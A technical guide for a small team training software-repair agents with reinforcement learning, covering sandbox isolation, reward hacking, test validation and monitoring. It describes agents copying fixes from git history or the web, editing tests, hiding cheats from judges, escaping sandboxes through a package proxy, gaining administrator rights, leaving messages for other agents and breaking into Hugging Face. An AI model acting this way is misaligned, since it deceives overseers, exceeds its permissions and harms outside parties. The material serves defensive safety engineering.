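In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a four-part network policy for a setup close in scale to the example team's. On one node with eight GPUs, they trained models with four and nine billion parameters to repair software. The same node ran up to 252 sandboxes under k3s, a compact version of Kubernetes.

1. **Block by default.** The cluster's network layer refuses all direct outbound connections from a sandbox, including those to the metadata addresses. It leaves open only a tunnel back to the trainer and a connection to a package proxy.

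2. **Provide packages through a proxy.** The proxy is a server that fetches software packages on the sandbox's behalf. It requires authentication and serves only the sandboxes.

3. **Enforce the block outside the sandbox.** Programs usually learn which proxy to use from environment variables, such as `HTTPS_PROXY`. The agent can read these variables and delete them, and its programs will then try to connect directly. If the variables were the only restriction, those connections would succeed. In Arctic-SWE they fail, because the rule sits in the network, where the agent cannot change it.

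4. **Check at start-up.** Each new sandbox tries to connect to three metadata addresses: 169.254.169.254, 169.254.170.2 (which Amazon uses for containers) and fd00:ec2::254 (the equivalent for the newer internet protocol, IPv6). If any of them answers, the rollout fails before the agent begins.

The start-up check makes the system fail closed, meaning it stops if a protection is missing. Liu and colleagues had good reason to want this, because a different safeguard had been missing in an earlier run. They noticed only after 240 training steps, when they began checking the result instead of trusting the set-up script.

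However, the check can pass even when the agent can still reach the internet. A university server has no metadata service, so the three addresses don't respond even if the whole policy is missing. On a cloud server, a rule that blocks only those addresses would pass the check but leave the rest of the internet open. A team that copies the check should add an outside address that is certain to respond when the block is off.

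The policy appears to work. When Liu and colleagues had a 27-billion-parameter model attempt 60 repair tasks with the network open, it fetched the project's source code from the internet in seven attempts. Their audit found no such case in 60 attempts under isolation. Isolation led them to drop only nine of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, those whose official tests contact outside websites and time out without a connection.

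### The same rules for the example team

On a single Docker host, the example team can do without a network policy altogether if the program that runs the agent stays outside the sandbox. That program can pass commands in with `docker exec`, which doesn't use the container's network. The team then starts each sandbox with one extra option:

```
docker run --network none ...
```

The container keeps only its internal address, 127.0.0.1, so a test that starts a local web server still works. The agent cannot reverse the setting unless it escapes the container or gains access to the Docker socket. The verifier's sandbox needs the same setting, because the tests also run the agent's code.

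For tasks that install packages, the team can create a Docker network with the `--internal` option, which gives it no route to the outside, and attach the sandbox and a package proxy to it. The proxy also joins an ordinary network, so only the proxy can reach the package source directly. Sandboxes on the same Docker network can still contact one another, and they can usually reach services on the host that listen on all addresses. Giving each sandbox its own network keeps the sandboxes apart, but Docker's default settings have room for only about 30 networks, so the team would have to enlarge the address range for 128 sandboxes. Recent versions of Docker offer an `isolated` gateway mode that blocks access to the host services.

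The server's own firewall is a useful second layer. If the trainer always opens the connection to the sandbox server, the server doesn't need to open connections to the trainer, so the team can block all outbound connections from the server except those to the package source. The team can also switch off the metadata service in the cloud provider's settings. A team that uses a hosted sandbox service should look for the equivalent settings and test them the same way.

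On a small Kubernetes cluster, a short policy blocks traffic in both directions for every sandbox in a group, which Kubernetes calls a namespace:

```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: no-traffic
  namespace: sandboxes
spec:
  podSelector: {}
  policyTypes: ["Ingress", "Egress"]
```

The empty selector applies the policy to all sandboxes in the namespace, and since the policy lists no exceptions, it permits nothing. A second policy can then allow traffic to the package proxy's address and port. The team should give the sandboxes the proxy's numeric IP address so that they don't need name lookups, which can carry data out.

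Kubernetes accepts a network policy even when the installed network software ignores it. K3s enforces policies by default, but Flannel, a common choice, does not when used alone. Policies also don't apply to a sandbox that shares the host's network (`hostNetwork: true`). The network policy standard always allows traffic between a sandbox and the machine it runs on, so on a one-node cluster the policy may not protect Ray or the inference server from the agent. Keeping those services on 127.0.0.1 helps, and moving the sandboxes to a separate machine helps more. The team should create the policy before the first sandbox, because a sandbox that starts earlier may run unprotected for a while.

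In the network test from the previous section, the team can use a small web server of its own as the outside address.

| Attempt from inside the sandbox | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Connect to the three metadata addresses | No connection |
| Connect to the team's outside web server, by name and by number | No connection |
| Try again after deleting the proxy variables | No connection |
| Connect to the host, Ray, the inference server and the reward server | No connection |
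| Connect to a neighbouring sandbox | No connection |
| Fetch an approved package through the proxy | Success |
| Ask the proxy for another website, or try to upload a package | Refusal |

The team should run the test once with the block switched off. If the outside web server doesn't respond even then, a lack of response during the real test doesn't show that the block works.

The first two connection attempts should run at the start of every rollout. A blocked connection often gives no reply, so the program has to wait for a timeout. If the attempts run in parallel with a one-second timeout, 204,800 rollouts in 128 sandboxes would lose about 27 minutes over the week. When the check fails, the trainer should discard the rollout, as with any infrastructure fault, and stop the run, because a rule missing from one sandbox is probably missing from others.

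### Tasks that need packages, a search engine or a live site

Most bug-repair tasks need no network connection if the image already contains the right software. For the rest, the team can choose among several substitutes for the internet.

| Method | Suitable for | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-built image | Ordinary bug repair | No connection at all | The agent cannot install anything new |
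| Local mirror, a stored copy of chosen packages | Tasks that include installation | No outside connection during the run | Someone has to choose and store the packages |
| Package proxy | Tasks with unpredictable packages | Wide choice, little storage | Has its own internet connection |
| Recorded pages | Search and reading | The same results every time | Covers only what someone recorded |
| Mock service, a local imitation | Tasks that send messages, orders or files | The agent can write as well as read | May behave differently from the original |

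For packages, pre-built images are the best starting point, followed by a mirror. A mirror frozen at a fixed date also keeps out malicious packages released after that date and newer versions of the task's project that already contain the answer.

A flaw in a shared package proxy can give an agent a way out, because the proxy is connected to both the sandboxes and the internet. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach*, OpenAI's models used an unknown flaw in such a proxy to leave a closed test environment in July 2026, then broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI has since removed some shared services and redesigned its network so that a break-in at one supporting service does not open the others. The example team can apply the same idea by running the proxy on its own small server, with no keys on it and no route to the training node.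 The proxy should contact only the package source and refuse uploads. A proxy that refused uploads would have stopped Mythos 5 from publishing its package.

Liu and colleagues reduce the exposure further when they evaluate models on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of repair tasks. The agent has no network access while it works, and the package proxy is available only during grading. The proxy still needs the same protection because the agent's code runs during grading, but the agent can no longer explore it step by step.

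For web search, the team can save a fixed collection of pages and run a small search engine over it on the internal network. This also keeps the reward consistent, because live pages can change during a week of training, and an answer that was right on Monday may score 0 on Friday. For tasks in which the agent has to send something, the team can use mock services. Some of the nine tests that Liu and colleagues dropped send files or login details to httpbin.org, a public site for testing web requests. Its software is open source, so a local copy could probably make several of those tasks usable again.

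Network access is hardest to restrict when agents need live sites, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found when it deliberately gave agents internet access to download tools for a capture-the-flag exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models, including 10 in which agents took unauthorized action against real people and organizations. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented several identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI had not told the agents to limit their online activity, and an error in some prompts made the task look impossible by permitted means. AISI now requires a justification for each grant of internet access and is building finer network controls.

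Limiting the agent to one well-known site may help less than it seems. An allowlist (a list of permitted destinations) that contains only GitHub can still let the agent download almost any program or post in public. In AISI's test, one agent left messages on GitHub offering to cooperate with other agents, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left. If a task needs a live site, the example team should use one it controls or permit only reading from specific pages. Before training starts, it should also confirm that the target is online and the task is solvable. Anthropic gives its partners the same advice, because an agent that cannot reach its target often looks for another way.

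## Building tasks and rewards that do not teach cheating

Even without a network connection, an agent may find the answer to its task inside the sandbox. Copies of software repositories often include later versions that contain the bug fix the agent is supposed to write. The agent may also be able to edit the tests, or the tests may be so weak that a wrong solution passes. Each of these shortcuts earns the full reward, so training makes it more common.

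### How training strengthens a cheat

Suppose the model makes eight rollouts of one task. Two pass by altering the tests, and the other six try to fix the bug and fail. The rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433, so the GRPO formula gives these advantages:

- cheating rollout: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73
- honest failure: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58

The update therefore makes the cheat more likely and the behavior in the six honest attempts less likely, including any sensible debugging. If no rollout solves the task honestly, the advantages change as follows as the cheat spreads.

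| Cheats among eight rollouts | Advantage of each cheat | Advantage of each honest failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none left |

As cheating becomes more common, each cheat is reinforced less, but each honest failure is penalized more. When seven rollouts cheat and the eighth tries to repair the program but fails, the eighth gets an advantage of −2.65. Once all eight cheat, every advantage is zero, so nothing in this task trains the model to stop cheating. An honest success would not change this, because it would earn the same reward of 1 as the cheats.

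Liu and colleagues saw a cheat spread this way when they trained a nine-billion-parameter model in sandboxes that contained each repository's full history. The share of rollouts in which the agent looked at history later than the version it was supposed to repair rose from about 5 per cent at step 10 to 99 per cent by step 200, and the habit added 0.30 to the mean reward. This happened even though their update rule does not divide by the standard deviation and so would give the two cheats above only +0.75 each. At that pace, the example team would spend the second half of its 400 steps training a model to look up answers.

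Training can reinforce a cheat only after the model has tried it, and some cheats are hard to find. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes many attempts to train Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters to exploit coding tasks. The models learned this very slowly, if at all, unless they were prompted to look for exploits. A model can probably discover the cheat of reading a repository's history much more easily, since it takes one command that programmers use every day.

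Tasks that are too difficult are especially likely to teach cheating. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a training framework from Huawei and the Chinese University of Hong Kong that builds on verl. A 27-billion-parameter model failed all four attempts at 72.7 per cent of the paper's candidate tasks. When all eight rollouts in a group fail, the model normally learns nothing from them. But if one rollout succeeds by cheating, it gets an advantage of +2.65, and training reinforces only the cheat because no honest rollout succeeded.

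Du and colleagues kept only tasks that the model solved one to three times out of four, mainly to avoid wasting computing time. The example team can use the same filter to remove tasks that can only be passed by cheating. It should run the filter with its own model and only after closing the shortcuts, because otherwise the filter will count some tasks as solved when the agent only looked up the answers.

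### Cursor's audit of looked-up answers

Agents often look up answers even when nobody is training them. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, published the clearest figures in June 2026. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, by Jain, describes how the company used an AI agent to audit 731 rollouts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. The auditor saw the task and the complete rollout, but not whether the solution had passed.

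In 57 per cent of the rollouts, Opus found the official fix on the public web and copied it almost word for word. In 9 per cent, it took the fix from the repository's history. Liu and colleagues quote these figures as shares of the cheats, but Jain gives them as shares of all rollouts. Of the successful solutions, 63 per cent came from retrieving the fix.

Cursor then removed the history and restricted internet access. Opus's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7 to 54.0 per cent. Opus seems not to have needed most of the answers it looked up, since retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 percentage points of its original score but closing both routes lowered the score by only 14. In training, each unnecessary lookup would replace an attempt the model could have learned from.

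An older model, Opus 4.6, lost less than one point, and Jain concludes that newer, more capable models cheat far more. But the gaps were generally smaller for OpenAI's models, so capability can't be the whole explanation. Cheating also increased when Cursor told the agents in the prompt to keep working without stopping.

Liu and colleagues tested a 27-billion-parameter model with access to both an open network and the history. It cheated in 19 of 60 attempts, taking the fix from the history in 17 of those and reading the hidden tests in 13. Closing both routes lowered its score from 65 to 50 per cent. A nine-billion-parameter model cheated much less in the same open setting, but the run that reached 99 per cent also used a model of that size, so a small model that rarely cheats before training can learn to cheat almost every time.

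Cheating is also harder to undo in training than in testing. A tester can close the routes that allowed cheating and measure the score again, but Liu and colleagues point out that a model that has learned to look up answers needs retraining.

### Hiding the history and the tests

Git, the standard program for tracking versions of code, stores a project's history in a folder next to the code. Task collections often copy the whole folder, including versions from after the bug was fixed. The maintainers of SWE-bench have removed these later versions from their images, including those for SWE-bench Verified. But Liu and colleagues found them in SWE-bench Pro and in most of the collections they trained on, so a team has to check every collection it uses.

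Liu and colleagues remove the history when they prepare each sandbox:

1. Detach the working copy from its branch, so that deleting the branch doesn't damage it.
2. Delete every branch and tag.
3. Remove the links to copies on other servers.
4. Clear Git's record of earlier positions.
5. Delete the stored versions that nothing refers to any more.

The set-up script continues even if it fails to remove the repository's history, so that a slow clean-up never ends a rollout. This makes it easy to miss that the history is still there. In the team's earlier run, this safeguard was missing for 240 training steps. The team now checks that no branches, tags or server links remain, whatever the script reports.

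Cursor uses a simpler method that also suits the example team. It deletes the Git folder and starts a new history with a single commit, then restores the original history for scoring if the tests need it. The team can replace the history once, when it builds the image, and check the result before training.

Du and colleagues list the cheats and grading faults they found while developing LEGO-RL. The rates come from before they added the defences.

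| Problem | How often | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reads the history | 4.6–20.5% | Reduce the history to one version while the agent works |
| Agent downloads the fix | 1.9% | Block outbound traffic from a separate component that the agent cannot change |
| Agent edits the tests | 2.4–19.4% | Add the tests only for grading and undo any edits to them |
| Verifier applies the official fix itself | 2.5% | Remove the task |
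| Verifier needs the internet | Not measured | Put everything it needs in the image |
| Program is only partly installed | Not measured | Stop and report a set-up failure instead of a reward of 0 |

The fault in the fourth row is easy to miss because the reference solution correctly passes. But an empty solution also passes, so running both, as advised earlier, would reveal the fault.

Du and colleagues grade each rollout in the sandbox where the agent worked. Amazon's method of grading in a second, fresh sandbox is safer, because an agent that replaced a system program, as some of DeepSeek's agents tried to do, could affect grading in the same sandbox. The example team should copy only the source files of the program the agent was working on into the fresh sandbox, and take the tests, their settings and the verifier from its own storage.

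The tests have to load the agent's code, so that code runs during grading and could end the test program early in a way that looks like success. Liu and colleagues therefore give a reward of 1 only if the results file lists every expected test as passed. If the test program stops early, some tests are missing from the file and the rollout scores 0.

A team should not assume that its framework does any of this. Du and colleagues compared LEGO-RL with ten other frameworks, including verl, SkyRL-Agent and rLLM. They credited two with partial defences against reward hacking and found no reported defences for the other eight. Their ratings may be biased because these frameworks compete with LEGO-RL, but a team can check its own framework by looking for the Git folder in a running sandbox.

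### Checking that the tests reward the right solution

An agent can also earn the reward with a wrong solution, without touching anything it shouldn't. Developers usually check a task by running its tests on the broken program, where they should fail, and on the official fix, where they should pass. This doesn't show whether the tests give the right result for any other solution.

Liu and colleagues applied the usual check to 21,099 tasks from three open collections, and 17,861 passed. They then had a 27-billion-parameter model write plausible but wrong solutions, and scored these with the verifier they use in training. In 5,351 of the tasks that had passed the check, or 30 per cent, a wrong solution earned the full reward. One task, based on a bug report, required a function that inverts black-and-white images. The only test that counted towards the reward called the function but did not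 check its result, so a patch that returned the image unchanged passed.

Tests can also be too strict. In 17.6 per cent of the tasks, a correct solution failed because it differed from the official one. One task was based on a report that a program's help text left out an option. A patch that added the option to the text scored 0, because the test also required the function to return the text instead of printing it. An honest agent usually fails such a task, so the rollouts that pass are likely to be lucky guesses or cheats.

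These rates come from the model's own account of its tests, but a training experiment supports them. Liu and colleagues had the model write stricter tests for the weak tasks, then trained on the same 4,889 tasks with either the original or the stricter tests. The trained model scored 59.1 per cent on SWE-bench Verified at step 200 with the stricter tests, but never above 55.5 per cent in 350 steps with the original ones.

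The better model, trained with revised tests, scored lower during training. By step 250, it had solved 29.0 per cent of its tasks in all eight rollouts of a group, compared with 40.9 per cent for the model trained with the original tests. Some of the apparent success under the original tests was evidently false. Each model was trained only once, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

The example team could reasonably start with a sample of 50 tasks. A language model can write one tempting wrong solution and one unusual correct solution for each task, and the verifier can score both. At the rates above, the verifier would accept a wrong solution on about 15 of the 50 tasks and reject a correct one on nine. The team can then repair the tests, or drop a collection that has higher error rates.

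### Scoring an honest failure

An agent that can't solve a task needs a way to finish without cheating. The team can give it a command to report the task as unsolved, and score that report 0, like any other failed attempt. In their later runs, Liu and colleagues use three rewards: 1 if the tests pass, 0 for a real attempt that fails or runs out of turns, and −1 for output that was never a valid attempt, such as a malformed command. They don't penalize running out of turns, since that would discourage the agent from exploring.

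The example team could also apply the −1 to confirmed cheating. In the group with two cheats and six honest failures, this would exactly reverse the advantages, giving the cheats −1.73 and the failures +0.58.

A small bonus for admitting failure can teach the model to give up on difficult tasks. If seven rollouts fail with a reward of 0 and the eighth gives up and receives a bonus of 0.1, dividing by the group's standard deviation gives the eighth an advantage of +2.65.

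Penalties for long rollouts also encourage the agent to quit early. When Liu and colleagues tried them, the agent's score on SWE-bench Verified peaked at 60.0 per cent at step 250 and fell to 20.3 per cent by step 350. A fixed limit on turns and time caps the length of rollouts without changing the reward for attempts that stay within it.

Rewarding a successful rollout can also reinforce mistakes that other software corrected. Liu and colleagues gave four open frameworks a set of malformed commands, and each framework repaired and ran most of them. The repairs sometimes changed what a command did. When a command contained instructions both to list files and to delete a folder, the parsers kept the second and deleted the folder. None of the frameworks lowered the reward for such errors, so a rollout that passed despite them earned full credit. Rejecting malformed commands during training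 avoids rewarding them.

### Reading rollouts and testing on other tasks

Closing known shortcuts doesn't reveal new ones, so someone has to read the rollouts that earn reward. The team should focus on the highest-scoring ones, especially when a task suddenly goes from no passes to eight or a solution passes after very little work. Even a random sample is useful early on. If 5 per cent of rollouts contain cheating, as Liu and colleagues saw at step 10, someone who reads 50 at random has a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one cheat.

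A language model can do the first check for cheating. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) built programming tasks in which agents could easily cheat, for example by writing the expected answers into the program or editing the test files. They compared three detection methods against human reviewers. A language model judge detected clear cases very well, and extra hidden tests added little.

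That result is plausible because a hidden test doesn't separate cheating from an honest mistake when both fail, and a copied official fix passes every test. Hiding the score from the judge, as Cursor did, helps because a pass then can't make a suspicious rollout look legitimate.

Tasks the model never trains on are more useful for judging the run as a whole. The team can test the latest checkpoint on 100 of them every 50 steps, for example. If the training reward rises but the score on these tasks doesn't, the model is learning something other than repairing software.

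The comparison also catches problems unrelated to cheating. In one of Liu and colleagues' runs, a four-billion-parameter model reached 64.2 per cent on SWE-bench Verified at step 250, then lost 8.6 points over the next 200 steps. Their measure of the training reward fell by only about 3 per cent because it counted tasks the model had already mastered as still solved. The separate tasks need the same protection as the training tasks, because both scores will rise if the agent can look up the answers to both sets.

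Impossible tasks are another good way to test for cheating. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic made versions of common benchmarks that were impossible to solve honestly, according to NIST, the US standards agency. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. The example team could make 20 such tasks by changing a test in each so that it contradicts the bug report. Any pass would almost certainly be a cheat. The team would need to keep these tasks out of training, because a cheat that passed there would earn the largest possible advantage.

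### Why a cheat can matter beyond its task

A learned cheat wastes part of the run and produces a weaker model. It may also change how the model behaves in situations unrelated to the task. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) tested this at Anthropic in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They used invented documents or prompts to teach a pretrained model about ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks from the company's own training.

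The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious people, pretend to share its developers' aims and attempt sabotage, although nobody had trained it to do so. This may be because a model that repeatedly does something it associates with dishonesty comes to act like a dishonest character in general.

Three remedies worked:

- preventing the cheating in the first place;
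- adding more varied safety training, because training on ordinary chat questions improved answers in chats but left the misbehaviour in agentic tasks;
- telling the model during training that the cheat is acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. The model still cheats, but the cheating no longer spreads to other behaviour.

The evidence for small open models is weaker. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, describes a repeat of the experiment at the UK's AI Security Institute using Olmo models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and OpenAI's open models with 20 and 120 billion. In one version, the prompt described three cheats and asked the model not to use them. All four models learned to cheat under most settings.

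The wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. In the four worst runs of this version, the models misbehaved in an average of 4.0 to 6.4 per cent of cases across six tests. Most of this came from one or two tests. In one of these, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model had an opportunity to frame a colleague and did so in 27 per cent of cases.

In the other version, the models learned about cheating from about 70,000 invented documents. One run with the smaller Olmo model then reached 65 per cent on the colleague test. In two of the larger models, however, the documents increased misbehaviour even before reinforcement learning, so the cheating was not the only cause. The results for inoculation prompting were too noisy to show whether it helped. A small team therefore has good reason to prefer prevention, the remedy that also protects the training itself.

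Two other studies from 2026 concern a narrower change, in which the model learns to pursue whatever its grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader rewarded one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader rewarded.

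*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) offers a mathematical account of why traits like reward-seeking spread. It predicts that training on more varied tasks with the same amount of computing favours strategies that work on all of them, such as seeking reward. Variety alone therefore doesn't protect against cheating, and a team that adds many new kinds of task should check each new verifier as carefully as the first.

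### Penalties and the risk of teaching concealment

Some shortcuts are impossible to close because the agent needs the same tool for honest work. In the outside-request task from *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, for example, the agent may use the service but only up to a limit. Shen subtracted a fixed penalty from the score of any rollout that broke a stated limit:

reward = task score − λ × violation

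Here violation is 1 if the agent broke a limit at any point and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the penalty, which Shen set to 1. The best permitted strategy earns more than the best violation only if λ is larger than the difference between their task scores. The table compares three versions of the model on this task.

| | Before training | Trained on the task score | Trained with the penalty |
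|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that broke the limit | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Tasks completed within the limit | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Useful work under the limit, from 0 to 1 | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Useful work with wider permission | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

The penalty removed most of the violations with little loss of permitted work. Under the limit, the agent did less useful work than the model trained on the task score alone, but much of that model's extra work came from requests it was not allowed to make. When given wider permission, the agent used the additional requests and did nearly as much work as that model.

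The effect also carried over to 32 new tasks in which the rules changed while the agent was working. The agent trained with the penalty completed 89.1 per cent of them within the rules, compared with 53.1 per cent for the agent trained without it. When Shen added the penalty to a model that had already learned to break the limits, the violations fell only partly. A team should therefore include the penalty from the first training step.

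The main objection to penalizing visible cheating is that the model may learn to hide it. This could happen because the update rule reinforces undetected cheats more strongly when other cheats are penalized. Suppose two of eight rollouts cheat and six fail without cheating, but the check catches only one of the cheats. With a penalty of 1, the detected cheat scores 0, like the failures, and the hidden one keeps its reward of 1. The hidden cheat's advantage rises from +1.73 to +2.65. If the detected cheat scores −1 instead, the hidden cheat's advantage is +2.00, which is still higher than with no penalty.

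This objection has less force against Shen's penalty, because his software records every request and the agent can't alter the record. It applies much more to a language model's assessment of a rollout, which different wording might change. Shen did not test whether his penalty taught concealment. Few real tasks come with such a complete record, but the example team can get one for some acts, such as changes to the test files or requests that pass through a proxy.

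Penalising what the model writes in its reasoning is riskier still. The *Tmax* agent that read a secret key had first written in its reasoning that doing so was cheating, which made the case easy to recognise. A penalty for such remarks would probably stop the remarks before it stopped the cheating.

Reasoning can become uninformative even without this kind of penalty. Golechha and colleagues found models that cheated while their reasoning described an ordinary attempt at the problem. This happened more often when a common training setting that keeps the model close to its original behaviour was set high. They searched for keywords to detect mentions of cheating, which is a rough measure, but the examples show that innocent-looking reasoning is weak evidence of an honest solution.

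The example team should close shortcuts whenever it can and penalise only acts that it can record completely. It should keep the judge's verdicts out of the reward so that training does not reward the model for deceiving the judge. If the penalised acts become rare but the judge keeps finding cheats, the model has probably switched to a different cheat. The team should then repair the task and resume from a checkpoint saved before the new cheat became common, since further training may not fully remove it.

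## Noticing misbehaviour and stopping the run

Suppose one rollout in 100,000 contains a serious unauthorised act, such as an attack on another machine. Nobody knows the real rate for ordinary training runs. In its security tests, where the models had orders to attack something, Anthropic found about four times as many. At the rate of one in 100,000, the example team can expect:

- 204,800 / 100,000 = about two bad rollouts in the whole run
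- 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^204,800 = an 87 per cent chance of at least one
- 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^500 = a 0.5 per cent chance of finding one by reading 500 rollouts at random

Reading rollouts at random works for a cheat that occurs in one rollout out of 20. For an act that occurs in about one out of 100,000, the team would have to read about 69,000 rollouts to have a 50% chance of finding an example, which would take 1,155 hours at a minute each. To find such rare acts, the team needs signals that point to particular rollouts.

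### Why the rate changes during a run

The formulas assume that every rollout carries the same risk and that no rollout affects another. Neither assumption holds in training.

The risk changes during a run because training changes the model. Suppose the rate of bad rollouts is one in 100,000 for the first 50 steps and then doubles every 50 steps because the act helps earn reward. The run then contains about 65 bad rollouts, compared with two if the rate had stayed constant, and half of them fall in the last 50 steps. Reading 500 rollouts from the whole run gives a 15 per cent chance of finding at least one bad rollout, while reading 500 from the last 50 steps gives a 47 per cent chance. The team should therefore keep reading throughout the week and take most of its sample from the newest checkpoints.

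Bad rollouts also tend to cluster. The eight rollouts of a task share a model, files and faults, so if a missing file leads one agent to search the network, others may do the same. If bad rollouts always came in groups of eight, the same average rate would give only a 23 per cent chance of any in the run, but a run that had any would have at least eight. When the team finds a bad rollout, it should read the rest of its group and every earlier rollout of that task.

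### What each signal can show

The reward curve averages 512 rollouts at each step, so one extra success moves it by 0.002. An agent that repairs the bug and also scans the network earns the same reward as one that only repairs the bug, and successful cheating raises the curve. The loss is even less informative, because the advantages in each GRPO group add up to zero, which keeps the main part of the loss close to zero whatever the model does. ROME's training curves looked normal, and its developers learned of the problem from firewall alerts.

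| Signal | What it can show | What it misses | Usual delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked connections | Attempts to reach other machines | Acts inside the sandbox or through a permitted proxy | Seconds |
| Processor and GPU use | Mining and runaway programs | Brief or light activity | Minutes |
| Unusual commands | Searches for keys, hidden tests or other machines | Anything nobody thought to list | Seconds |
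| Dummy credentials | Someone collecting keys and trying them | Acts that need no key | Seconds to days |
| Cloud bill and list of resources | Servers or storage that the team did not create | Misuse of a node with a fixed price | Hours to a day |
| Second model reading the logs | A series of steps with a suspicious aim | Acts missing from the log, and some that are in it | Minutes to hours |

Blocked connections are the best place to start looking for misbehaviour, but a sandbox started with `--network none` leaves no firewall record of them, so the team has to search the output of the agent's commands for connection errors. If the sandboxes use a package proxy, it is easier to check the proxy's list of refused requests. Harmless programs also try to connect, for example to check for updates, so the team should first run the reference solutions and note which destinations they try, then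 set an alert for any new ones.

Amazon found that coding agents leave most of their reserved processor time unused, so a sandbox that runs at full load for ten minutes stands out. Some of these sandboxes will be compiling a large program. A process that keeps running after the agent's command has ended is more suspicious. On the training node, the GPU driver lists the programs that use each GPU, and any program other than the trainer and the inference server needs an explanation.

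A dummy credential is a fake key that no legitimate program needs. OpenAI has been adding these decoys to its research systems since its 2026 incident. The example team can put one in the sandbox and a different one on the training node, where only an intruder or an escaped agent should find it. Some security services supply keys that send an alert when anyone tries to use them. These alerts can't get out of a sealed sandbox, so there the team has to search the agent's commands for the key. An attempt to log in with the key is strong evidence of misbehaviour, but reading it is weak evidence, because an agent that searches every file for a word may print the key by accident. The file should have a dull name and no text inviting the agent to use the key, since Zhang and colleagues showed that planted text can itself prompt misbehaviour.

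A cloud bill arrives late, but it can reveal that account keys were stolen when every other signal has failed. It won't reveal cryptocurrency mining on the example team's node, because the node costs $24 an hour whatever it computes. Checking the account's list of servers, storage and network addresses every day is quicker than waiting for the bill.

A team can use a second model to judge the purpose of a series of commands. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example from the company's internal use of a persistent model. The model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to its problem, and it disguised a login token after a scanner blocked it. The sequence was unacceptable even though each step could pass as acceptable. OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reads the whole session and can pause it.

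The review can wait until a session ends. Tarre (2026) describes in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* how OpenAI's earlier system read each completed coding session and sent suspicious cases to people. This approach suits a small team, provided that faster signals can stop the run in the meantime.

False alarms limit what a second model can do alone. If it wrongly flags 1 per cent of ordinary rollouts, the example team gets 2,048 false alarms along with its two real cases. Checking the false alarms at three minutes each would take 102 hours. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, it would take about ten hours.

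### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Several of these signals appeared weeks before OpenAI understood what its agents were doing. In July 2026, agents in one of its security tests broke out of their sandboxes and into Hugging Face's systems. The test, ExploitGym, asks an agent to attack a program through a specified flaw and retrieve hidden text called a flag. OpenAI ran it without some of the safeguards it uses in its products, to measure the models' full abilities.

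The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but they could fetch software from a package server called Artifactory. The trouble began on that server during training, two months before the break-in. The dates below come from two OpenAI documents, the technical report and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
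|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run left a note on the package server asking other agents for a missing file | No known response |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through the server | Around this time, one internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Agents in a security test became administrators of the server and scanned the internal network | An alert led staff to the test, but those on call advised that it did not have to stop |
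| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents made the server unavailable | Staff opened a security incident, withdrew the agents' credentials and began rebuilding the server |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board | Security tests had resumed the day before |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not detect the attack |
| 19 July | Agents became administrators of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert about unusual account activity led to the investigation that stopped the tests |

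OpenAI's later search found earlier traces, including a file that an agent wrote to the server on 20 April and a failed attempt on 8 May to get online. The decisive alert came 68 days after the first note.

The response was delayed even though the responders had the relevant data. By 27 June they had linked the network scan to a test in which agents were using the package server as a message board. Yet on 5 July, the leaders of the response did not understand that the board existed or what it meant. They treated the event as a compromised server, repaired the server and let the tests continue. OpenAI concedes that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, count the sightings in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July as missed chances.

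Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files it had preserved, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them, which linked the two investigations. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first saw the incident mainly as a security problem and only later as models using unacceptable strategies on hard tasks.

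#### Probing increased during training

OpenAI reviewed the training of the model behind most of the attack. In one of the runs that produced the model, agents probed more often for unintended ways to solve tasks as training went on. One agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent gained administrator rights in its environment, changed the time and received the reward, which reinforced the method.

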